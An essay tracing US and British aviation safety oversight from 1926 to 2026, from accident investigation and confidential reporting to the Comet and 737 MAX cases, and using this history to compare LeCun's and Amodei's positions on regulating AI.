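# Aviation's safety record and the case for regulation or industry learning in AI

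## 1926 to 1974: a federal regulator, then a separate accident investigator

Airline flying in the United States was dangerous in the 1920s and is now very safe. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) draw opposite conclusions from that change, depending on whether they credit government rules or what engineers and airlines learned from crashes.

A regulator is a public body that sets binding rules, grants or refuses permission, and can punish. In US aviation today, it is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An accident investigator is a public body that finds causes and recommends changes but cannot impose them. In US transport, it is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Certification is a regulator's finding, before use, that an aircraft, part or operator meets set safety standards. Industry learning means that companies change their designs and practices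 in response to accidents, near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and shared data, whether or not a rule requires it. Regulation and industry learning overlap, since regulators often turn lessons from a crash into rules for everyone.

### Who wanted the Air Commerce Act

In 1920 the United States had neither a regulator nor an investigator for civil flying. Pilots needed no licence, and many flew surplus military aircraft from town to town selling rides. The Post Office ran the largest regular service, the air mail, and the work was deadly. Only eight of the first forty pilots it hired were alive eight years later, according to Houston Johnson's *Taking Off* (2011).

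Private bodies filled part of the gap. *Divided by Design* (Woolard, 2026), a history thesis on aviation oversight, describes how an association of aircraft insurers required every insured aircraft to register with Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company. The company inspected aircraft, assessed pilots and published its own safety standards in 1921. But the scheme covered only people who bought insurance, and airlines still had no liability insurance in 1925.

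In 1921 more than fifty representatives of airlines, manufacturers and pilots petitioned the president for federal leadership. Houston Johnson explains their reasons. Manufacturers hoped that official certificates would weed out unsafe designs and persuade the public to trust the rest. Airlines feared a different set of laws in every state. Both wanted the government to mark and light air routes. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, later explained that no company would do this itself because its competitors could use the lights for free. He called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the federal government". The archivist Charles Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers the remark not quite accurate and describes an aviation lobby whose members distrusted one another and often could not agree.

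Several bills to regulate aviation failed before 1925. That year, Congress let the Post Office contract out its mail routes to private companies. This drew investors into aviation, but nobody supervised the companies carrying the mail. That autumn, General Billy Mitchell, who wanted a single government department for all flying, accused the administration of criminal neglect. President Calvin Coolidge responded by appointing a board under the banker Dwight Morrow. The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses and recommended keeping civil and military aviation separate, with a civil bureau inside the Department of Commerce.

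Some members of the House of Representatives thought the resulting bill gave the Secretary of Commerce too much power. Others worried about the cost of airports or landowners' rights to the air above their property. Federal control of flights within a single state caused the most concern. As Downs recounts, the final compromise left airports to local government and limited federal licensing to interstate and international flying, but required everyone on the federal airways to obey federal traffic rules. Coolidge signed the bill on 20 May 1926.

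The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* gave the Secretary of Commerce power to register aircraft and rate their airworthiness, examine pilots, set traffic rules, and suspend or revoke certificates. The Secretary could also build and run navigation aids. One clause let officials accept reports from qualified people employed by manufacturers, so the regulator could rely on company engineers from the start.

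The same law made it the Secretary's duty "to foster air commerce". It put the duty to investigate accidents and publish their causes in the same section, headed "Promotion of air commerce", rather than with the regulatory powers.

A new Aeronautics Branch put the law into effect under William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer who had written much of the bill. Its first rules, issued on 31 December 1926, ran to 45 pages. *The first regulations* (Parks, 2011) describes one test in which a fully loaded aircraft had to fly five figure eights around two pylons 1,500 feet apart without varying more than 200 feet in height. A private pilot needed ten hours of solo flying. Owners had to inspect an aircraft every 24 hours and more closely after every 100 hours. The Branch also built equipment, and by January 1929 it had lit the last unlit section of the transcontinental airway, according to the FAA's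 short biography *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*

### What the industry resisted

Support for regulation was weakest on the legal requirement that the government publish the causes of accidents. MacCracken at first released detailed reports. After pilots, manufacturers and operators protested, the Branch instead published half-yearly statistics showing the percentage attributed to each type of cause. Randy Johnson (2000) traces the dispute through the newspapers and the Senate in *The "Rock"*.

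In January 1930, an airliner crashed and burned near Kansas City. Company employees destroyed the wreckage and threatened photographers. A Department of Commerce inspection supervisor had given permission to dismantle the aircraft, and he defended the decision by saying, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public". The duty to promote aviation had clearly got in the way of the duty to investigate accidents. Senator Hiram Bingham, who had until then defended the Branch's policy, asked in the Senate whether aviation companies were blocking his bill for public investigations because they feared the effect on their business.

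The case for secrecy had some merit, though. MacCracken argued that witnesses gave franker opinions in confidence. Bingham himself later told the Senate about a fatal crash that the inspector could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot admitted privately that the two had been drinking. Bingham's bill would give investigators the power to compel witnesses and have them publish their reports, but nobody could use a report as evidence in a suit for damages.

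The Senate passed over the bill in June 1930. Randy Johnson attributes the change in policy to the March 1931 crash that killed Knute Rockne, the country's best-known football coach, and to the press coverage that followed. The change was incomplete at first. Time magazine reported in 1935 that publication of reports on fatal accidents had become mandatory only a year earlier.

The claim that the industry welcomed regulation is about half right. Companies asked for national licences, for certificates that would reassure customers, and for navigation equipment at public expense. In 1936 the head of the airlines' trade association was still urging the government to join the operators in providing more weather stations, beacons and research, at an estimated $14 million. But companies fought disclosure, which could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Workers also objected to some rules.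 In 1960 the airline pilots' union sued, without success, to block an FAA rule that required its members to stop piloting airliners at 60. These cases are too few to show that the industry resisted safety rules in general, but they do show that its enthusiasm for a regulator in 1921 did not mean it would accept every later requirement.

### What the accident counts can show

The accident rate in the late 1920s appears to have been very high. According to Jeff Marcus, a division chief at the NTSB cited in an MIT article, 1929 was the worst year on record, with 51 accidents, equivalent to 7,000 a year by today's standards. The 51 cannot include every crash, because *Safer Than Motoring*, a 1930 newspaper report, gives the National Safety Council's figure of 485 deaths in civil aviation for 1929. The smaller number presumably covers only airlines or some classes of accident.

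A count is also hard to interpret without knowing the amount of flying, which was growing fast. Air mail pilots flew about 2.1 million miles in 1925 and 7.0 million in 1928, according to the trade magazine *Aviation* (1929). If the risk per mile had stayed the same, accidents would have more than tripled. According to the 1930 newspaper report, the death rate from flying doubled between 1927 and 1928, but that rate was per inhabitant, so it would double if twice as many people flew at the same risk.

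Scheduled airlines flew more miles per accident between 1929 and 1934. Official figures for late 1929, as Time reported them, imply roughly one accident for every 200,000 miles on scheduled airlines and one for about every 74,000 miles on sightseeing and other casual flights, so a combined figure for civil flying hides a large difference. In the first half of 1932 the airlines had 67 accidents, more than the 51 reported for all of 1929, but they flew 368,185 miles per accident, according to *U.S. Air Line Accidents* (1933). By 1934 the figure was nearly 700,000.

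Between 1933 and 1934, airline accidents fell from 101 to 73 while passenger deaths rose from 8 to 21, according to the Bureau of Air Commerce's annual report, as summarised in Time. With numbers this small, those two years could be used to argue either that safety had improved or that it had declined.

The improvement per mile is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show whether regulation or industry learning was responsible, because licences, lit airways, radio beacons and metal aircraft all arrived in the same few years. The Rockne crash shows how hard the causes are to separate. Moisture had weakened the glue in the aircraft's wooden wing. The government then acted against wooden wings and manufacturers moved to metal, and Woolard counts both changes among the crash's effects.

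### The regulator investigates itself

On 6 May 1935, at about 3:30 a.m., a Transcontinental and Western Air (TWA) airliner crashed in fog near Atlanta, Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico. The Department of Commerce investigated the crash. Its Bureau of Air Commerce (formerly the Aeronautics Branch) licensed the pilots, inspected the aircraft and ran the radio beacons along the route. The bureau's *Report of the Accident Board* (1935) records that two department officials questioned 59 witnesses and collected 907 pages of testimony.

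In conclusions reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they blamed the pilot for continuing after he found that he could not communicate effectively with the ground. They blamed TWA's ground staff for clearing the flight from Albuquerque with a radio the staff knew was faulty, and for being slow to redirect it once the weather worsened. They also cited a bad forecast from the Weather Bureau, which was part of the Department of Agriculture. They listed no fault by the Bureau of Air Commerce.

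A Senate committee under Royal Copeland reopened the matter. Time's *Safety Search* reported on the hearings in 1936. TWA's president, Jack Frye, testified that the Kansas City radio beam had been off while the aircraft was overhead in fog, and that the accident might not have happened if the beam had been working. Charles Dolan, one of the committee's investigators, said that the Bureau blamed more than 80% of crashes on weather or on the people flying the aircraft. He estimated that air transport had become five times safer since 1927 and gave the airlines most of the credit. The committee's final report blamed the crash on the Bureau's mismanagement, including too little money for navigation aids, according to Origins' *Aviation Disasters that Improved Safety*.

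Frye and the Bureau had equally strong interests in whether the beam was blamed. The committee did clear a government airway keeper stationed near the crash, but the country still had no finding from anyone without a stake in the answer.

Congress tried to create a separate accident investigator. The *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* moved regulation from the Department of Commerce to a new Civil Aeronautics Authority and created alongside it an Air Safety Board, which investigated accidents and could recommend rules but not make them. The board lasted less than two years. Franklin Roosevelt defended its abolition in his 1940 *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*. He argued that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which would both investigate accidents and write safety rules, would allow "prompt translation of findings into corrective action". He also promised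 savings on salaries.

The timing was odd because the airlines had just had a record year. Nine passengers died in 1939, all before the end of March, while travel grew by an estimated 40%, according to Time's *Safety Upstairs*. Two years is too short a period to credit the Air Safety Board with that result. Roosevelt's argument was also fair, since an investigator that can't change the rules has to wait for someone else to act. But the change brought back the old conflict of interest, because the Civil Aeronautics Board now had to judge whether its own rules had contributed to a crash.

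### The Grand Canyon collision and the FAA

On 30 June 1956, a TWA Constellation and a United Air Lines DC-7, both from Los Angeles, collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Controllers did not keep aircraft apart in that airspace, so each crew had to see and avoid the other plane. The Civil Aeronautics Board concluded that the pilots had not seen each other in time, but could not determine why.

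Industry learning could do little to prevent midair collisions. A company can redesign a wing or retrain a crew, but it cannot direct its competitors' aircraft, let alone the air force's. Keeping traffic apart across a continent took radar, controllers and one authority that everyone had to obey. Two collisions between airliners and military jets in the spring of 1958 again showed the need for a single authority over civilian and military aircraft.

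In August 1958, Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Act*, which created an independent Federal Aviation Agency with authority over airspace for both civil and military aircraft. The agency took over air traffic control, navigation aids and certification from the older civil aviation administration, and the power to write safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Board kept fares, routes and accident investigation, so the body that investigated crashes no longer wrote the safety rules. The conflict between safety and promotion remained, and the Act's long title still referred to "the regulation and promotion of civil aviation".

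Woolard argues that separating accident investigation from regulation, which the creation of the NTSB in 1967 completed, was necessary for sustained improvement in safety. That claim is too strong for the early decades, because airlines more than tripled their miles per accident between 1929 and 1934 under a regulator that investigated itself and for much of that time published very little. Separation may well have mattered more later, once the easy causes of accidents were gone, but jet engines and radar spread in the same years as the new institutions and may also explain the improvement.

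### How the NTSB works

In 1966 Congress created a Department of Transportation and placed two bodies in it: the FAA, renamed from Agency to Administration, and a new National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took over accident investigation in 1967. The president appoints the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. At first the Board depended on the department for money and administrative support, although its work included criticising the department's own agencies. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 ended this dependence. Its drafters reasoned that an investigator cannot properly judge other agencies' rules and practices unless it is entirely independent of them. The Board became "a totally independent Federal agency" on 1 April 1975 (NTSB, *We Are All Safer*, 2005). Later proposals for a body to investigate AI use the NTSB as their model.

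After a major crash the Board sends a team under an investigator in charge, who invites organisations with useful technical knowledge to join the investigation. The Board calls this the party system. The parties usually include the airline, the makers of the aircraft and engines, and the unions. The FAA takes part by right. Lawyers, insurers and people with claims may not join. The parties' specialists work in groups on subjects such as engines or air traffic control, and an NTSB investigator leads each group.

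The system exists because a few hundred government employees cannot know every aircraft as well as the people who designed it, and because a manufacturer that learns of a defect on the spot can start fixing it before any report appears. It also carries a risk, since the company explaining the wreckage may later have to pay for the accident. The Board limits that risk by keeping the parties out of its analysis. They help gather facts and may submit proposed conclusions, but the staff draft the report and the five members decide. The Board also opens a public docket with the groups' factual reports, so that outsiders can check the conclusions against the evidence.

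The members then vote on the probable cause, a short statement of what most likely caused the accident, often with a list of contributing factors. The statement assigns no legal liability. They also issue safety recommendations, which ask a regulator or company to make a change but have no legal force. Under the 1974 Act, the Secretary of Transportation must answer within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, but the FAA can still refuse. Roosevelt identified this weakness in 1940, and Congress accepted it in exchange for the investigator's independence.

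Federal law forbids anyone to use the Board's accident report in a civil suit for damages. This rule goes back to the dispute over secrecy, and its wording is close to that of Bingham's 1929 bill. Courts do admit the investigators' factual reports, so a victim's family can show a jury the measurements and maintenance records, but it has to prove fault with its own experts.

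## 1975 to 2026: confidential reporting, joint safety teams and their limits

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Dulles airport near Washington, flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach when they were about 40 miles from the airport. The pilots took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, a height that was safe only closer to the airport. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* says the NTSB blamed unclear air traffic procedures and a misunderstanding between pilots and controllers about each other's responsibilities.

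About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a clearance in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crew realised this after landing and told their company, which warned its own pilots. The warning did not reach TWA, but accounts differ on how far the information went. The magazine Aviation Safety reports that the warning stopped at United. *Secret is safe*, published by the private pilots' association AOPA, says that United had reported the incident but the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

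FAA witnesses told the NTSB that they had not known pilots might misread the phrase "cleared for the approach". The Board did not accept this, noting in its report that various organisations had seen the problem for several years (quoted in US Deadly Events' *TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*).

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The NTSB recommended a national system for reporting incidents, and the FAA started one in the spring of 1975. It offered confidential reporting, which protects the identity of people who report errors and hazards and gives them some protection from penalties. But pilots were wary of it. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced the FAA's, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people hesitate to describe their own mistakes to an authority that can punish them.

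The FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA does aviation research but cannot fine anyone or suspend a pilot's certificate. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

Anyone involved in flying can file a report. The form includes a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. In the process Reynard describes, a lawyer first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. The system doesn't protect those reports, so NASA forwards them to the authorities with the name attached. Specialists study the rest and may call the reporter with questions. They then return the date-stamped strip without keeping a copy, delete the names of people, companies and aircraft from the text, and replace airport names with "ZZZ". If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others after removing anything that identifies the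 reporter.

The returned strip proves that the person filed a report, which matters if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions under which the FAA imposes no fine or suspension, though it may still record a violation. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must have sent the report within ten days of the violation or of becoming aware of it.

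The waiver was broader until 1979. Reynard thinks keeping the broad version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He writes that a reporting system could conceivably work without the waiver, but not without the FAA's separate promise not to use the reports themselves as evidence.

Reports rose from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), an article in the system's newsletter, CALLBACK, counted 338,000 reports in the first twenty years without one breach of confidentiality. These totals suggest that people trusted the system, but they don't show whether flying became more or less dangerous, because a rise in voluntary reports may only mean that more people chose to file them.

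### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

US airline accidents killed 380 people in 1996, 340 of them in two crashes, ValuJet Flight 592 and TWA Flight 800. A White House commission responded in February 1997 by calling for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, as Matthews (2007) recounts in *A Stellar CAST*. A month earlier, the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the Air Line Pilots Association had begun the industry's own effort by forming a strategy team, according to Bozin in *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*.

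The government and industry efforts soon merged into the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a standing joint safety team whose members include airlines, manufacturers, pilots' and controllers' unions, the FAA and NASA. CAST studies accident data and agrees on safety measures, but it cannot order anyone to adopt them.

It first ranks types of accident by how much they add to a passenger's risk of dying. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one full planeload, and one that kills half counts as half. Dividing the total by the number of flights gives the chance of dying on a flight picked at random. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, published figures showing that from 1987 to 2000 US airlines lost the equivalent of 43.9 full planeloads in about 118 million departures, or one for every 2.7 million. Loss of control in flight accounted for 26.4 of those planeloads, and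 crews flying a working aircraft into the ground, as on TWA 514, accounted for another 8.5, so these two types of accident made up about 80% of the risk.

CAST then picks the measures that would remove the most risk at a reasonable cost, such as better terrain warnings or stall recovery training. Members agree to adopt them. The team tracks how many have done so and estimates the remaining risk.

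The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) itself calculated the often-quoted 83% fall in fatality risk over about a decade. The White House commission had instead set a target for the rate of fatal accidents, which counts a crash with one death the same as a crash with 200. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) allows a rough check of the 83% figure. It counts 13.9 planeloads of deaths over 23 years. At about ten million departures a year, that is one for every 16.5 million departures, or 84% below the rate for 1987 to 2000. This is close to CAST's earlier figure, but it covers a longer period and uses CAST's own method of counting.

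### Who gets the credit

Most of the long-run improvement came before either programme. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (2026) gives 10 fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown in the 1930s, 1 in the 1950s and 0.1 in the 1970s. Official data roughly match these rates. In 1934 the airlines flew about 51 million miles, so Bauranov's rate implies about five fatal accidents, which is plausible for a year with 21 passenger deaths. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* lists 90 accidents of all kinds in 1960 and 37 in 1975, when the airlines flew more than twice as far. Between those years, the fatal accident rate fell from about 1.5 to about 0.12 per 100 million miles.

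Worldwide, the risk of death fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to *Flying's never been safer, says MIT study* (2024). Aleksandar Bauranov writes that flying is now another 1,000 times safer than in the 1970s, but that cannot be right. It would mean one fatal accident per trillion miles, and US airlines fly only about eight billion miles a year.

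The hundredfold fall from the 1930s to the 1970s took four decades, an average of about threefold per decade. The 83% fall in risk during CAST's decade was about sixfold, since 17% of the risk remained. That was a faster rate, so the smaller total doesn't show that data sharing achieved less than what came before.

The speed of the fall doesn't show that CAST caused it either. The commission set its target just after a very bad year, so some improvement was likely even if nobody changed anything. Yearly deaths also varied too much for a few years of data to prove a trend, with 380 in 1996, 1 in 1998 and 3 in 2008. Risk was falling elsewhere too. MIT News reports one death per 1.3 million boardings worldwide in 1988–1997, one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017.

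The earlier hundredfold fall is no easier to attribute to any one cause, since flight simulators and better training arrived along with jets, radar and new rules. Engineers invented an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and some airlines installed it voluntarily. After TWA 514 crashed, the FAA made the alarm compulsory for large airliners. If fewer airliners then hit mountains, the engineers, the airlines that adopted the alarm early and the FAA can all claim some credit.

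Private flying has lighter rules than the airlines and a much worse record, with roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 hours. At that rate, US airlines, which fly close to 20 million hours a year, would have nearly 200 fatal accidents annually. Private pilots can use ASRS too, which suggests that confidential reporting alone does not produce airline-level safety. But they also fly simpler aircraft, often alone and from small airfields, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of rules. Some people think the rules make the gap worse. The economist David Henderson, in a discussion at Econlib (2021), called FAA regulation of small aircraft "horrendous" and blamed it for the age of the private fleet.

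### The case for sharing without punishment

The Econlib discussion was about a 2021 article by Andy Pasztor, who had covered aviation for the Wall Street Journal since the mid-1990s. Pasztor wrote that US airlines had carried more than eight billion passengers over 12 years without a fatal crash. He credited a small group of federal regulators, airline executives and union leaders. After the crashes of the 1990s, they started voluntary reporting programmes that shared data between airlines and did not punish mistakes.

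This argument is strong because it explains how the improvement could have happened. Once crashes are rare, investigators can't learn enough from them, and most of the remaining evidence is what pilots know about their own mistakes that didn't end in a crash. Inspectors couldn't find most of these mistakes on their own, and the threat of punishment gives pilots a reason not to report them.

But the bargain needs a regulator, because a promise to waive a penalty matters only if the regulator could have imposed one. In Pasztor's own account, federal regulators were among the founders. Voluntary programmes also leave out companies that don't want to join. Since 2018 the FAA has required scheduled airlines to run safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing risks. In April 2024 it extended the requirement to charter airlines, air tour operators and some manufacturers,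 according to the FAA's *Safety*. Voluntary sharing probably deserves much of the credit for finding hazards, but it cannot make a reluctant company fix them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor made flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals.

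The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees, much as the 1926 Act had let officials rely on manufacturers' staff. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know the full extent of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

The FAA also failed to act on what it learned from the first crash. It estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, but it told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

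In the Econlib discussion, one reader offered Boeing's punishment as a counterexample to Pasztor's case. Another replied that Boeing's mistake wasn't an honest one and that the company admitted it only when forced. The second reader has the better argument, since ASRS doesn't protect deliberate violations either. The crashes do show a limit of the accident figures. Foreign airlines were flying both aircraft, so neither crash counts against US airlines, even though both happened during Pasztor's 12 safe years. The FAA now says it delegates less to manufacturers and more closely supervises the work it still delegates.

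### The 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the eastern bank at the route's 200-foot limit would have passed only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. The controller had relied on the helicopter's crew to see the jet and avoid it.

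This was a known danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters, according to Michigan Public (2025). That is about one event for every 62 operations. In 85 of the events, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told reporters that the FAA could have used the data at any time, according to FlightGlobal.

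According to the Board's full analysis, which Homendy (2026) presented in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the FAA's air traffic organisation had most of the data. One of its automated systems flagged 874 events around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers mainly asked whether anyone had broken a rule and classed none of the events as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period.

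The airline had its own pilots' reports but no access to the FAA's radar-based measurements. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots had filed no reports of near collisions in the area. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered a collision alarm in an airliner, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

Controllers at the airport understood the risk best. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route and repeated the proposal in later years, but the FAA did neither. It also refused to mark danger areas on the helicopter chart because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

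The Board placed the main blame on the FAA. The statement of probable cause in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* begins with the FAA's decision to put the route so close to a runway approach and its failure to review routes and data or act on recommendations. It also cites air traffic control's overreliance on pilots seeing each other, the helicopter crew's failure to avoid the jet, the tower team's high workload, and the Army's failure to teach pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The Board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

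The FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating aviation, so it was partly responsible for checking its own work, as the Bureau of Air Commerce had been in 1935. This time an independent investigator, the NTSB, could openly blame the regulator, but the FAA had not acted on its earlier recommendations. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). Aircraft near busy airports must already broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, and ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows pilots the traffic around them. In November 2024, two months before the collision, the FAA told the NTSB that it would "not pursue additional ADS-B operator requirements at this time".

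The jet's existing system warned its crew of nearby traffic about 20 seconds before impact. By design, it gave no instruction to climb or descend so close to the ground. The NTSB found that a system using ADS-B In could have given the first alert 59 seconds before impact. That would have given the crew a much better chance of avoiding the helicopter, though they might still have hit it.

### Congress steps in

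The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, and the House of Representatives passed a competing bill, the ALERT Act. In February 2026 the NTSB criticised the House bill, as first introduced, for leaving out many of its recommendations, including a requirement for ADS-B In. The version the House passed was broader than the Senate's bill and tried to address all 50 recommendations.

On 17 November 2026, leaders of the two chambers' transportation committees agreed that any civilian aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that the rules for military aircraft remained in dispute. The Army helicopter had not been broadcasting its position, under an exemption for sensitive government missions. The NTSB found that this did not contribute to the collision, because radar was tracking the helicopter and the jet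 had no equipment to receive the broadcast. The lack of a broadcast would matter once airliners carried ADS-B In.

The committees settled the military terms on 7 December. Military aircraft would need the equipment too, and the exemption would no longer cover routine or training flights, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The bill would also require safety reviews of helicopter routes and an expert panel to assess the FAA's safety management. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reported that committee leaders expected to include the bill in a year-end package, but Congress had not yet voted on it.

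## 2023 to 2026: aviation as an argument for and against regulating AI

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the history of the jet engine to argue that fears about AI were premature. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both begun warning that AI might threaten humanity. LeCun told the BBC that people worried because they couldn't imagine how anyone would make AI safe. He compared this to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one. Engineers later made turbojets "incredibly reliable and safe", he said in remarks quoted by 21st Century Chronicle, and he expected the same of AI. According to Gizmodo, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI then would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them.

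LeCun gave a longer version in a TIME interview titled *Yann LeCun*. He said that nobody would build a superintelligent system and just switch it on, as nobody would have put a thousand people on an untested jet and sent it across the Atlantic. He said airliners became safe through decades of "fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME's editors added a note to his answer, in which they wrote that this trial and error "resulted in thousands of passenger deaths over the years". LeCun also said that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent".

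He didn't mention regulators. The United States had regulated aircraft since 1926, and Britain had a board that checked new designs by 1937, so jet airliners were regulated from the start. But officials had written the rules for slower, much lower-flying aircraft.

LeCun has since come close to crediting a regulation with improving safety, though in cars. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says automatic emergency braking, which uses a type of neural network he helped develop, became mandatory in Europe, "leading to a 40 percent reduction in frontal collisions". The study he cites dates from 2015 and covers rear-end crashes. Europe did not require the systems in new cars until years later, so the study can't show the rule's effect.

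### The first jet airliner

The de Havilland Comet, a British airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The cabin expanded slightly on every flight and contracted on landing. Metal that easily survives one such load can crack after thousands of them, a process called fatigue. Engineers were already testing wings for fatigue, but until mid-1952 they did not see it as a danger to cabins.

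British rules required a test at one and a third times normal cabin pressure. De Havilland tested to twice normal pressure, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The company believed that a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue, and the Air Registration Board, which checked new designs for the government, agreed. In 1953, with Comets already in service, the Board proposed tests that would pressurise a cabin thousands of times. De Havilland's old test section withstood another 16,000 cycles before cracking at a window corner. The company expected each aircraft to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

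On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after only 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The British airline BOAC stopped its Comet services the next day. A committee of the airline, the manufacturer and the Board considered every cause it could think of and decided that fire was the most likely. It ordered many modifications, but none to protect the cabin's structure from fatigue. The Board saw no reason to keep the aircraft grounded, and the minister's safety advisers agreed, although they acknowledged that nobody had found the cause. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples after 900 pressurised flights, killing 21.

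This time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate. Its research establishment at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurized and depressurized the cabin to imitate flights. The cabin burst after a total of 3,060 real and simulated flights. De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch around the window corners, but Farnborough's measurements implied about 43,000 at the edge, where the crack began. Meanwhile, the Royal Navy recovered about 70% of the Elba aircraft from the seabed, and the wreckage showed fatigue at an opening in the roof for a radio aerial. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* corrects the popular story that a square passenger window failed.

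De Havilland's high-pressure test, an extra precaution, had helped to mislead the company. The test had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which lowered the stress there in later cycles, so the test section lasted far longer than the cabins that passengers flew in. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) accepted this as at least part of the explanation. It did not blame the company, which had followed what engineers then regarded as good practice.

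The Comet case gives LeCun's side considerable support. De Havilland's tests went beyond the rules, and a stricter regulator could not have demanded knowledge that nobody had. The lessons also spread without compulsion. According to Aerossurance, De Havilland published its findings and discussed them with organisations abroad. Boeing's 707 had backup load paths so that one crack would not destroy the cabin. However, Boeing may have owed less to the Comet than people often assume, because the 707's prototype first flew in July 1954, before the inquiry began.

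But the companies had changed everything they could think of and resumed flying without finding the cause. Finding the fault took a government laboratory and a naval search, and a ban on further flights kept passengers off the aircraft. In 1956 Britain also began requiring fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests. Every British manufacturer then had to avoid de Havilland's mistake, whether or not it had read the company's findings.

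The Comet case counts against the view that certification is enough, because the aircraft had a valid certificate and the Board approved its return to service. Airlines, manufacturers and insurers held twelve of the Board's eighteen seats, though the inquiry did not suggest that this had affected the Board's judgement.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that the government should regulate AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. He accepts part of LeCun's reasoning for 2023 and 2024, when, he writes, nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could easily have missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety tests. He thinks the risks are now clear, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model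 whose hacking abilities he says "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

LeCun and Amodei therefore disagree partly about what already exists. LeCun still thinks that AI with human-level understanding needs new scientific ideas. Amodei wants rules for dangers from models that companies already have, so LeCun's point about inventions that don't exist yet doesn't address those dangers.

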